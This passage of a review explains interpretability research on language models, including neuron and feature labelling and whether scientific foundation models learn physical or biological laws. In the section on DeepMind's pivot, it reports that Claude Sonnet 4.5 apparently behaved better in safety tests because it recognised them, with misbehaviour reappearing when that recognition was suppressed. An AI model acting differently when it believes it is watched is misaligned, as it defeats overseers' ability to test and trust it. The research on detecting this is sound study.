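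This is only one prompt, though, and an unusually tidy one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. The correction terms have no interpretation, and the graphs don't explain why attention went where it did.

Automation lets researchers search more prompts, but most of the graphs are still not very informative. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used software to label graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A language model picked the ten most promising graphs, and the researchers found two of those interesting. In one, the snippet described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model being studied continued with "Fork". Many features for rivers were active although the snippet didn't mention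 water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

### When a label is readable but wrong

Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave the label "the word *stop*" a high score because the word was there whenever the feature was active. But the label is wrong, since it also predicts activity on "bus stop" and "stop sign", where the feature is inactive.

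Common tests don't catch this kind of mistake well. In the one Korznikov and colleagues used, a language model sorts 50 passages that activate a feature from 50 random passages that don't. Few random passages contain "stop", so a model given a label that is much too broad can still sort nearly all of them correctly. A better test would include near misses, as Templeton and colleagues did when they tried their code-error feature on a misspelling in ordinary English. The opposite mistake is harder to detect. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring whether a feature responds to *all* the text that fits its label, because such text is hard to collect without bias.

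A label can also be right about what activates a feature but wrong about what the feature does. *ADAG* therefore generates separate descriptions of what activates a group of features and what the group contributes to the answer. The difference matters most for alarming labels, such as those of the deception and power-seeking features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A model needs some representation of lying even to summarize a novel about a liar. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

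A name for a feature is well supported if it predicts when the feature will be active, including on inputs that almost fit the name but don't, and what will happen when someone changes the feature. The Texas features pass much of this test, but most of the millions of features in these autoencoders have at most an automatically generated description.

An accurately named feature may still not be a natural part of the model. The smallest of the three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. All of these labels could be correct, but the autoencoders can't show whether Claude represents the city as one thing or eleven. Training an autoencoder again from a different random start can also produce different features, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known problems. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model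 necessarily has a single true set of concepts.

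## Are single neurons readable, and how much of a large model is understood?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a language model's own neurons seemed too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable after all. Cammarata had helped gather some of the evidence that the essay rejects.

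### A second look at the famous neurons

The best-known tangled neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Later layers would still need other neurons to tell a cat from a car, but that is true of any neuron that detects a simple shape.

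Cammarata also rejects the usual interpretation of a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which information about cars seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They had concluded that the network was storing "car" in those neurons so that a later layer could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

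An experiment on the whole network is more persuasive than either example. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a bigger network had several for different kinds. If networks mixed unrelated things whenever they ran short of neurons, the small versions should have mixed them the most, but they did not.

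Language models do much more varied work than image classifiers, so they need their own evidence. In the Qwen and Llama models that these studies use, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Both g and u are weighted sums of the list of numbers at a token's position. SiLU is a smoothed ReLU, so g works as a gate. If g is 3, the activation is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation is only about 0.3 in size whether u is 2 or −2. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles, and each may have its own function.

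Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The 90% and 1.7% figures don't measure the same thing because the tools, models and standards have all changed.

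The result depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this progression "recursive generalization" and thinks it explains most neurons that still appear to have more than one job. He also says that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations, and he cautions against relying too much on any single score.

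This explanation can mislead, because a researcher can connect almost any two things by taking enough steps between them, and someone who expects a connection will often find one. Watching a neuron develop during training helps, because it shows whether the steps happened in that order. Researchers could also write down what a neuron does and then test whether the description predicts its behaviour on new text.

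### Do the descriptions predict anything?

Cammarata's colleagues tried this in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides each neuron layer into many groups, called experts, and uses a router to pick a few of them for each token.

To find out which activations matter, they first kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts, at every layer and for every token, and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's weak activations usually look the most random, so this suggests that much of the apparent randomness has little effect on the output.

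AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This kind of test is lenient and would have passed the label "the word *stop*".

Another of their tests is harder to pass with a vague label. The researchers silenced a neuron, measured how much the model's predictions worsened, and then filled in activations that a model had guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. The guesses reversed 73% of the repairable damage. Models also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

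These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture what strong firings do. They are weaker evidence about the rest of a neuron's range, because the repair test covered only strong activations. Even when firing strongly, some neurons have more than one function. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important firings have a small number of functions.

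### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can fire on unrelated texts and still have the same effect each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, therefore examines the effects of neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John". An automatically generated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

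Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, w, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated w into words with the Jacobian lens, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced earlier in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer and a token.
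2. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change its final value, at that token and at every later one. The result is a grid of slopes called a Jacobian.
3. Average these grids over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one grid, J, for the layer.
4. Multiply a direction by J and apply the model's own last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

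In symbols, with W as the model's own table for turning a list into token scores and "norm" as its usual rescaling:

lens(w) = softmax(W·norm(J·w))

Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general effect from its effect in one particular prompt. Suppose a small push along w raises the score for "John" with a slope of 3 in one prompt and 1 in another. The average slope is 2, so "John" ranks high. A word whose score rises in only one of many prompts has an average near zero.

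Including later tokens also matters, because a method that looked only one word ahead could easily miss what the model has retrieved. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. The model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it reads the name, although the next word is probably something else.

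The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, so it has no entry for twenty-two in a model that stores each digit as a separate token. Its readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to positions whose slopes corrupt the average, and built a version that mostly discards those positions. The lens also finds the quantities a model is storing but not how the model calculates them, a limitation noted in the outside review.

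With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the count excludes a neuron that fires on many unrelated texts but contributes one concept. The count could also miss contributions that no single word expresses. But the result does answer a common objection to studying neurons, and Shone and Dunlap answered two more. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers are comparable. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

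The 2026 post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested two practical uses of neurons chosen by their descriptions and lens readings. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits with making neurons readable, so both findings may be correct for the networks they describe.

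### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured how few neurons a model needs, but they tested only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons it could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

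In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3, though these families covered narrower ranges of size.

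They also looked again at the model Goodfire had used. Besides the experts that the router chooses, it has a shared expert that is always on, which Goodfire had left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Selecting from all the neurons together reduces this to 12%.

The figures come from a newcomer's first post on the forum LessWrong and need an independent check. The post also doesn't test whether the neurons are readable. But if the count is right, anyone explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model chose one token would have to consider 286,000 active neurons, even if every one had a perfect label.

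### How 90% and 0.01% can both be offered

Cammarata's essay had many admirers online, but other researchers were less impressed. *MIT Technology Review* collected several replies, which *Media Monitor* summarized. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic view of the field.

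Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% don't contradict each other, because Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles that someone can label, while Hilton's is the share of a model's workings that anyone can explain.

Labeling every neuron in a network isn't enough to know what the network does, because that also depends on how the neurons combine. In the counting network for XOR, for example, both hidden neurons have clear labels. Changing the last weight from −2 to −1.5 leaves those labels exactly right, but the network then gives a wrong answer when both inputs are on.

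In a network with two hidden neurons, working out how the neurons combine takes one more line of arithmetic. With 286,000 active neurons, there are about 41 billion pairs, and that count leaves out attention, which a language model also has. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself sees open questions about how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits ARC's strict standard for understanding. Qwen3-32B has about a billion times as many parameters as the largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands. Even 0.01% of Qwen3-32B's parameters would be over 3 million, and nobody has explained anything close to that many to ARC's standard, so Hilton's estimate is if anything too high.

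Researchers have used several other measures, and each leaves something different out.

| What is measured | Model | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron poles with one main job (Cammarata) | Qwen3-32B | About 90% | How neurons combine |
| Damage repaired by guessing activations from descriptions (Tigges and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% of what could be repaired | Weak activations |
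| Prompts for which tracing gave satisfying insight (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Most of what happens on each prompt |
| Training computation that matches what an autoencoder preserves (Gao and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 10% | Whether people can read the features |
| Inner workings understood (Hilton) | The best models | Less than 0.01% | Any agreed unit to count |

A better measure would count behaviours that researchers can explain and predict, with a test for each explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show what this looks like for a single behaviour. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and held everything else at its average value. Their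 measure was

faithfulness = (circuit's preference − baseline) / (whole model's preference − baseline)

where the preference is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, and the baseline is the preference when every neuron is at its average. If the whole model favours "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone favours it by 3.8 and the baseline is 0, the faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, counting a neuron once for each word where the model uses it. Setting just those neurons to their average values removed nearly all of the preference. This circuit was as small as those made from autoencoder features. Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had examined the neuron layer's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Circuits built from that output were about 100 times larger.

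This explains which parts of the model control a behaviour, and the researchers tested the explanation on sentences they had held out. But the test covered only four simple kinds of sentence and a choice between two forms of one verb. Explanations like this cover a very small fraction of what a language model can do, though nobody can calculate the exact fraction without a full list of those abilities, which doesn't exist.

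### What a small rise in loss can hide

The 2.9% figure is based on loss, averaged over everything a model predicts. This breadth seems to avoid the problem, but a model can become much worse at some tasks with little change in the average.

The loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the average loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058 per token. Spread evenly, that makes each right answer about 6% less probable, which hardly matters. But the average would rise by the same amount if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the loss on the other 1% rose by 5.8. For those tokens, the probability of the right answer would fall by a factor of about 330, for example from 90% to 0.3%. If they were the results of calculations, the model could no longer calculate, even though its average loss had risen by only 2.9%.

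Small differences in loss can also represent a lot of training. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computation. He estimated that putting one autoencoder into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. An autoencoder could miss half a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

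Goodfire's cut probably does much less harm than that. If ten times as much computation lowers the loss by roughly 10%, which is plausible, then a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training with about half as much computation. That is still a substantial handicap, given that the model's weakest activations supposedly don't matter much.

The choice of text also affects the result. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argued that people want to understand models mainly to foresee unusual behaviour, so testing on ordinary documents is not enough. The post proposes tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also suggests that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

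### Two leading teams narrow their aims

By the time of this dispute, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They wrote that near-complete explanations still seemed far out of reach, and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete ones. They couldn't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time, and they didn't ask others to give it up.

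The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress partly by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that nobody knew how to interpret those scores, because a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic and it wasn't clear what a smaller error would let anyone do. Partly because of this experience, the team now prefers tasks with results that people can check.

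Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing a test. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They needed to know about only one direction and the effect of changing it, not how the whole model worked. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda uses the same case to show that a simple method can beat complicated ones.

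Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that a complete account had proved difficult. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

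## Do accurate scientific models represent the laws behind the data?

Even if researchers could label what every part of a large model represents, they still wouldn't know whether those representations match the laws that govern the planets, cells or proteins in its training data. A model can predict well from patterns that have little to do with those laws.

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. Astronomers could also use that law to calculate things they couldn't get from the ellipses alone, such as how hard the sun pulls on each planet.

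### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The network received only positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones.

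The network predicted orbits in new solar systems very well, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that predictions explain, so 1 is perfect.) A high R² is easy to reach here because planets don't move far between observations. The published errors imply that repeating a planet's last position would explain about 99.8% of the variation within its orbit. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and it was still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

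Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict forces, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. Newton's law gives the right answer:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers first gave the network 1% of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then repeated the test on 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network can't infer the size of the force from positions alone. The training data therefore included two true forces from every test system, which left only the distance to vary within each system.

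To find out what law the predictions implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁·m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
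| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples.

The predictions all came from one fine-tuned network, which computed the same function each time, so the network does not contain five laws of gravity. Symbolic regression has to return some formula, and if it returns a different one for each sample, probably no short formula fits. But the comparison shows that the method could have found Newton's law if the network's predictions had followed it.

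Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

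### The inductive bias probe

A network might represent masses, positions and velocities correctly and still be bad at calculating forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in one way rather than another from only a few examples.

The test starts from a list of states that someone has proposed. A state is everything that matters for what can happen next. In Othello, it is the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same one. If a network has learned to think of games in terms of boards, it should treat two sequences alike when they lead to the same board, even on a new task. The simplest version of the test has four steps:

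1. Give every state a random output, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples labelled this way.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of random outputs, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Two scores summarize the comparison. If φ(x) is the state of input x, and m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for it, then

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )
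D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

P is the probability over pairs of inputs and the random datasets. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, that is, whether it gives the same prediction for inputs in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, that is, whether it gives different predictions for inputs in different states.

Suppose inputs A1 and A2 are in state A, and B1 and B2 are in state B. The right output is 0 for state A and 1 for state B in the first dataset, and the reverse in the second.

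| How the learner generalizes | Predictions for A1, A2, B1, B2 in dataset 1 | In dataset 2 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By state | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same answer for every input | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Treats B2 as if it were in state A | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, A1 and A2 always get the same prediction and B1 and B2 never do, so R-IB is 2 out of 4. Of the eight comparisons between different states, the four that involve B2 give equal predictions, so D-IB is 1 − 4/8. Both scores are necessary because a learner that ignores its input, as in the second row, gets a perfect R-IB.

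With random outputs, two states often get the same output by chance, so even a perfect learner would have a D-IB below 1. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that a perfect learner gets 1 and an uninformative learner gets 0.

Orbits have continuous states, so two orbits rarely have identical ones. The researchers therefore checked whether the network made similar predictions for two orbits whenever a learner with the true states did. It often didn't, giving different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. It also gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

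### Legal moves instead of boards

The Othello results are harder to interpret. A transformer trained on Othello games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but had an R-IB of only 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. An untrained transformer, fitted to the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training therefore made the network more likely to confuse different boards.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping boards by their legal moves, which can be the same for different boards. To check, they calculated the D-IB score separately for pairs of boards with different legal moves and pairs with the same legal moves. The score was 0.63 for the first group and 0.46 for the second. When they fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes that didn't change the legal moves.

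This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier experiments in which researchers edited an Othello network's board representation and its predicted moves changed to match. A network can use the board to choose a move and still not rely on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples. In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to judge which colour had more discs on the board. The one that had already learned to predict moves was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one, so its earlier training must have given it useful information about the board. The inductive bias test also covered only the first ten moves of a game, so it can't show how networks treat later positions.

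Vafa and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the probe. Someone has to propose the states, so a low score shows only that the network doesn't generalize according to the proposed states.

### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. They found that part of the reason was how Vafa's team had encoded the positions. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), and the team had divided this range into 7,000 bins, each a separate token.

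A network starts with a random list of numbers for every token, so the lists for bins 3,500 and 3,501, which are next to each other in space, are initially as unrelated as those for bins 1 and 7,000. The network has to learn from examples which bins are close together. In the model that Vafa's team released, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its token with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't calculate an inverse-square force without distances, so Liu and colleagues consider the model's map of space too poor to support Newton's law.

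They may overstate this, because they probed only the network's token embeddings. The later layers probably computed finer detail in some form, since the network's predictions were so accurate.

Liu and colleagues then used a simpler task, predicting points on a wave, to measure how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

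Doubling the number of bins makes the error 2.5 times larger, and doubling the data makes it 2.2 times smaller. In larger experiments, however, the improvement from adding data slowed, and using fewer bins worked much better.

Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that accumulate when a network uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks with bins at every training set size tested.

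Even then, the networks didn't learn forces well. When a network was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it was given only two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

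Two positions are enough because, over a short time, a planet nearly continues in a straight line, and gravity bends its path a little:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

In Liu's data, the sun's pull at distance 1 produces an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull towards the sun subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives the planet's actual next position, (0.980, 0.199). A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

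The formula also shows a weakness in the evidence. The two components of the acceleration are weighted sums of the previous, current and next positions, so a linear probe could recover them from any layer that contains all three, whether or not the network calculates a force. The force's total strength isn't a weighted sum of positions, so recovering it is better evidence that it does.

The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent gravitational force, so the original failure wasn't inherent to the design. But Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't have that guidance. Choosing the most accurate network wouldn't have helped either, because the Keplerian networks, which had a longer memory, predicted orbits better. Liu and colleagues think they were more accurate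 because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

The Newtonian network also learned only part of Newton's law. Every planet in its data orbited a sun of the same mass, so it could not learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from linear probes, which show what information a network contains, while Vafa's test shows how a network generalizes. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian model would work better in situations unlike its training data.

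Even networks designed to contain a model of their environment may not have an accurate one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents with a component that is supposed to predict the results of their actions. They call this component faithful if it keeps all the information about the environment's state and meets the following condition:

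predict(encode(now), action) = encode(next)

Predicting the next internal state should give the same result as taking the action and then encoding what happened. The tasks were very simple, such as swinging up a pendulum. Some agents that learned from images did well even though their internal predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider made one of these agents plan with its predictions alone, its performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, because other components that help it choose actions had been making up for the poor predictions.

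### Genes that rise and fall together

Biologists would like to use networks to discover unknown laws, and one of their main questions is which genes control which others. Two networks, Geneformer and scGPT, learned from measurements of gene activity in about 30 million and 33 million human cells, respectively. Researchers hoped that the attention between genes in these networks would show which genes control which.

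Two genes are co-expressed when their activity rises and falls together. Neither necessarily controls the other, because a third gene may control both. To find out what a gene controls, biologists change its activity and measure which other genes respond, in an experiment called a perturbation.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used the results of such experiments to test how well Geneformer's attention picks out the genes that respond when another gene is turned down. Scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance.

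| Predictor | Leukaemia cells (K562) | Retinal cells (RPE1) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much the responding gene varies | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The last predictor gives the same ranking whichever gene was turned down, so its high score means that some genes tend to respond to almost anything. In the leukaemia cells, three simple statistics about each gene together scored 0.895, and adding attention changed the score by less than 0.001.

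Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, units that each calculate their own pattern of attention. Switching off the 50 heads that best matched a database of known gene regulation lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, which was statistically significant. The heads that best matched known regulation therefore mattered less for this task than random ones.

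The retinal cells are a partial exception, because attention contained information there that simple correlation didn't. The networks could also represent regulation outside attention. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) searched for it in both networks' residual streams. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched known biology, but the result was only 6.2% on the paper's measure of how specifically features respond to perturbations. It concludes that the networks represent co-expression and groups of genes that work together, but little about which genes control which.

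A network might predict the effects of perturbations even if nobody can find the reason inside it. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested this with five foundation models and two other deep networks. In one experiment, biologists had increased the activity of single genes and of pairs. The simplest way to predict the effect of a pair is to add the two separate effects:

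prediction for A and B = result for A + result for B − result with no change

If a third gene's activity, on a logarithmic scale, is normally 5.0, rises to 6.0 with A and falls to 4.5 with B, adding the two changes gives a prediction of 5.5 for A and B together. This rule can't predict interactions between A and B, yet every network had a substantially larger error than the rule did. The networks were also no better at finding interactions than a rule that always predicted no change. For single genes absent from the training data, no network consistently did better than predicting the average result of the other perturbations.

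The reason may be that observing more cells is not a good substitute for perturbing some of them. They found that a simple linear model improved more with information from earlier perturbation experiments than with what the foundation models had learned from millions of undisturbed cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and later results are more mixed. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 25 datasets and found that their ranking depended on the measure. For most datasets, predicted and real gene activity had a correlation above 0.95. But many perturbations change very little, so a prediction can score well by resembling an untreated cell, much as repeating a planet's last position does. The fine-tuned foundation models also gave predictions that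 were too similar for different perturbations. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that some newer measures favour foundation models and describes the question as open.

### Molecules that stay where nothing holds them

Protein models have a much better record. AlphaFold 3 and similar networks predict the shape of a protein bound to a small molecule, or ligand. Drug designers use these predictions to judge how a drug might fit its target. When the binding site is known, AlphaFold 3 places the ligand correctly in over 93% of cases on a standard test, compared with about 60% for a traditional physics-based method.

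In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) checked whether four of these models respond correctly when the forces change. They started with CDK2, a human protein that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket. All four models placed ATP roughly where it belongs. The researchers then replaced, in three different ways, the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and ran physical simulations to estimate whether ATP would still bind.

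| Replacement | Effect on the pocket | Chance that ATP is bound, in simulation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ATP fits | 61% | All four place ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | Removes the side chains that hold ATP | 42% | All four leave ATP in place |
| Phenylalanine, a bulky one | Fills the pocket | 0% | Two leave ATP in place, two shift it partly |
| Amino acids with very different properties | Changes the pocket's shape and chemistry | 0% | All four leave ATP in the pocket |

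In the simulation, ATP still binds almost half the time, so the glycine test isn't a clear failure. The failures on the other two tests are more serious. Several of those predictions had physically impossible overlaps between atoms, which a model that had learned the physics wouldn't produce. Leaving the ligand in its usual place doesn't necessarily mean the models predict that it binds, because they always have to put it somewhere.

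CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data. Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on a protein and drug that weren't, and three of the four models again barely moved the drug. They also tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. When the model had placed the ligand correctly in the original protein, it kept the ligand in the same position more than half the time after each kind of change. The prediction changed in the other cases, so the model isn't completely insensitive to the pocket.

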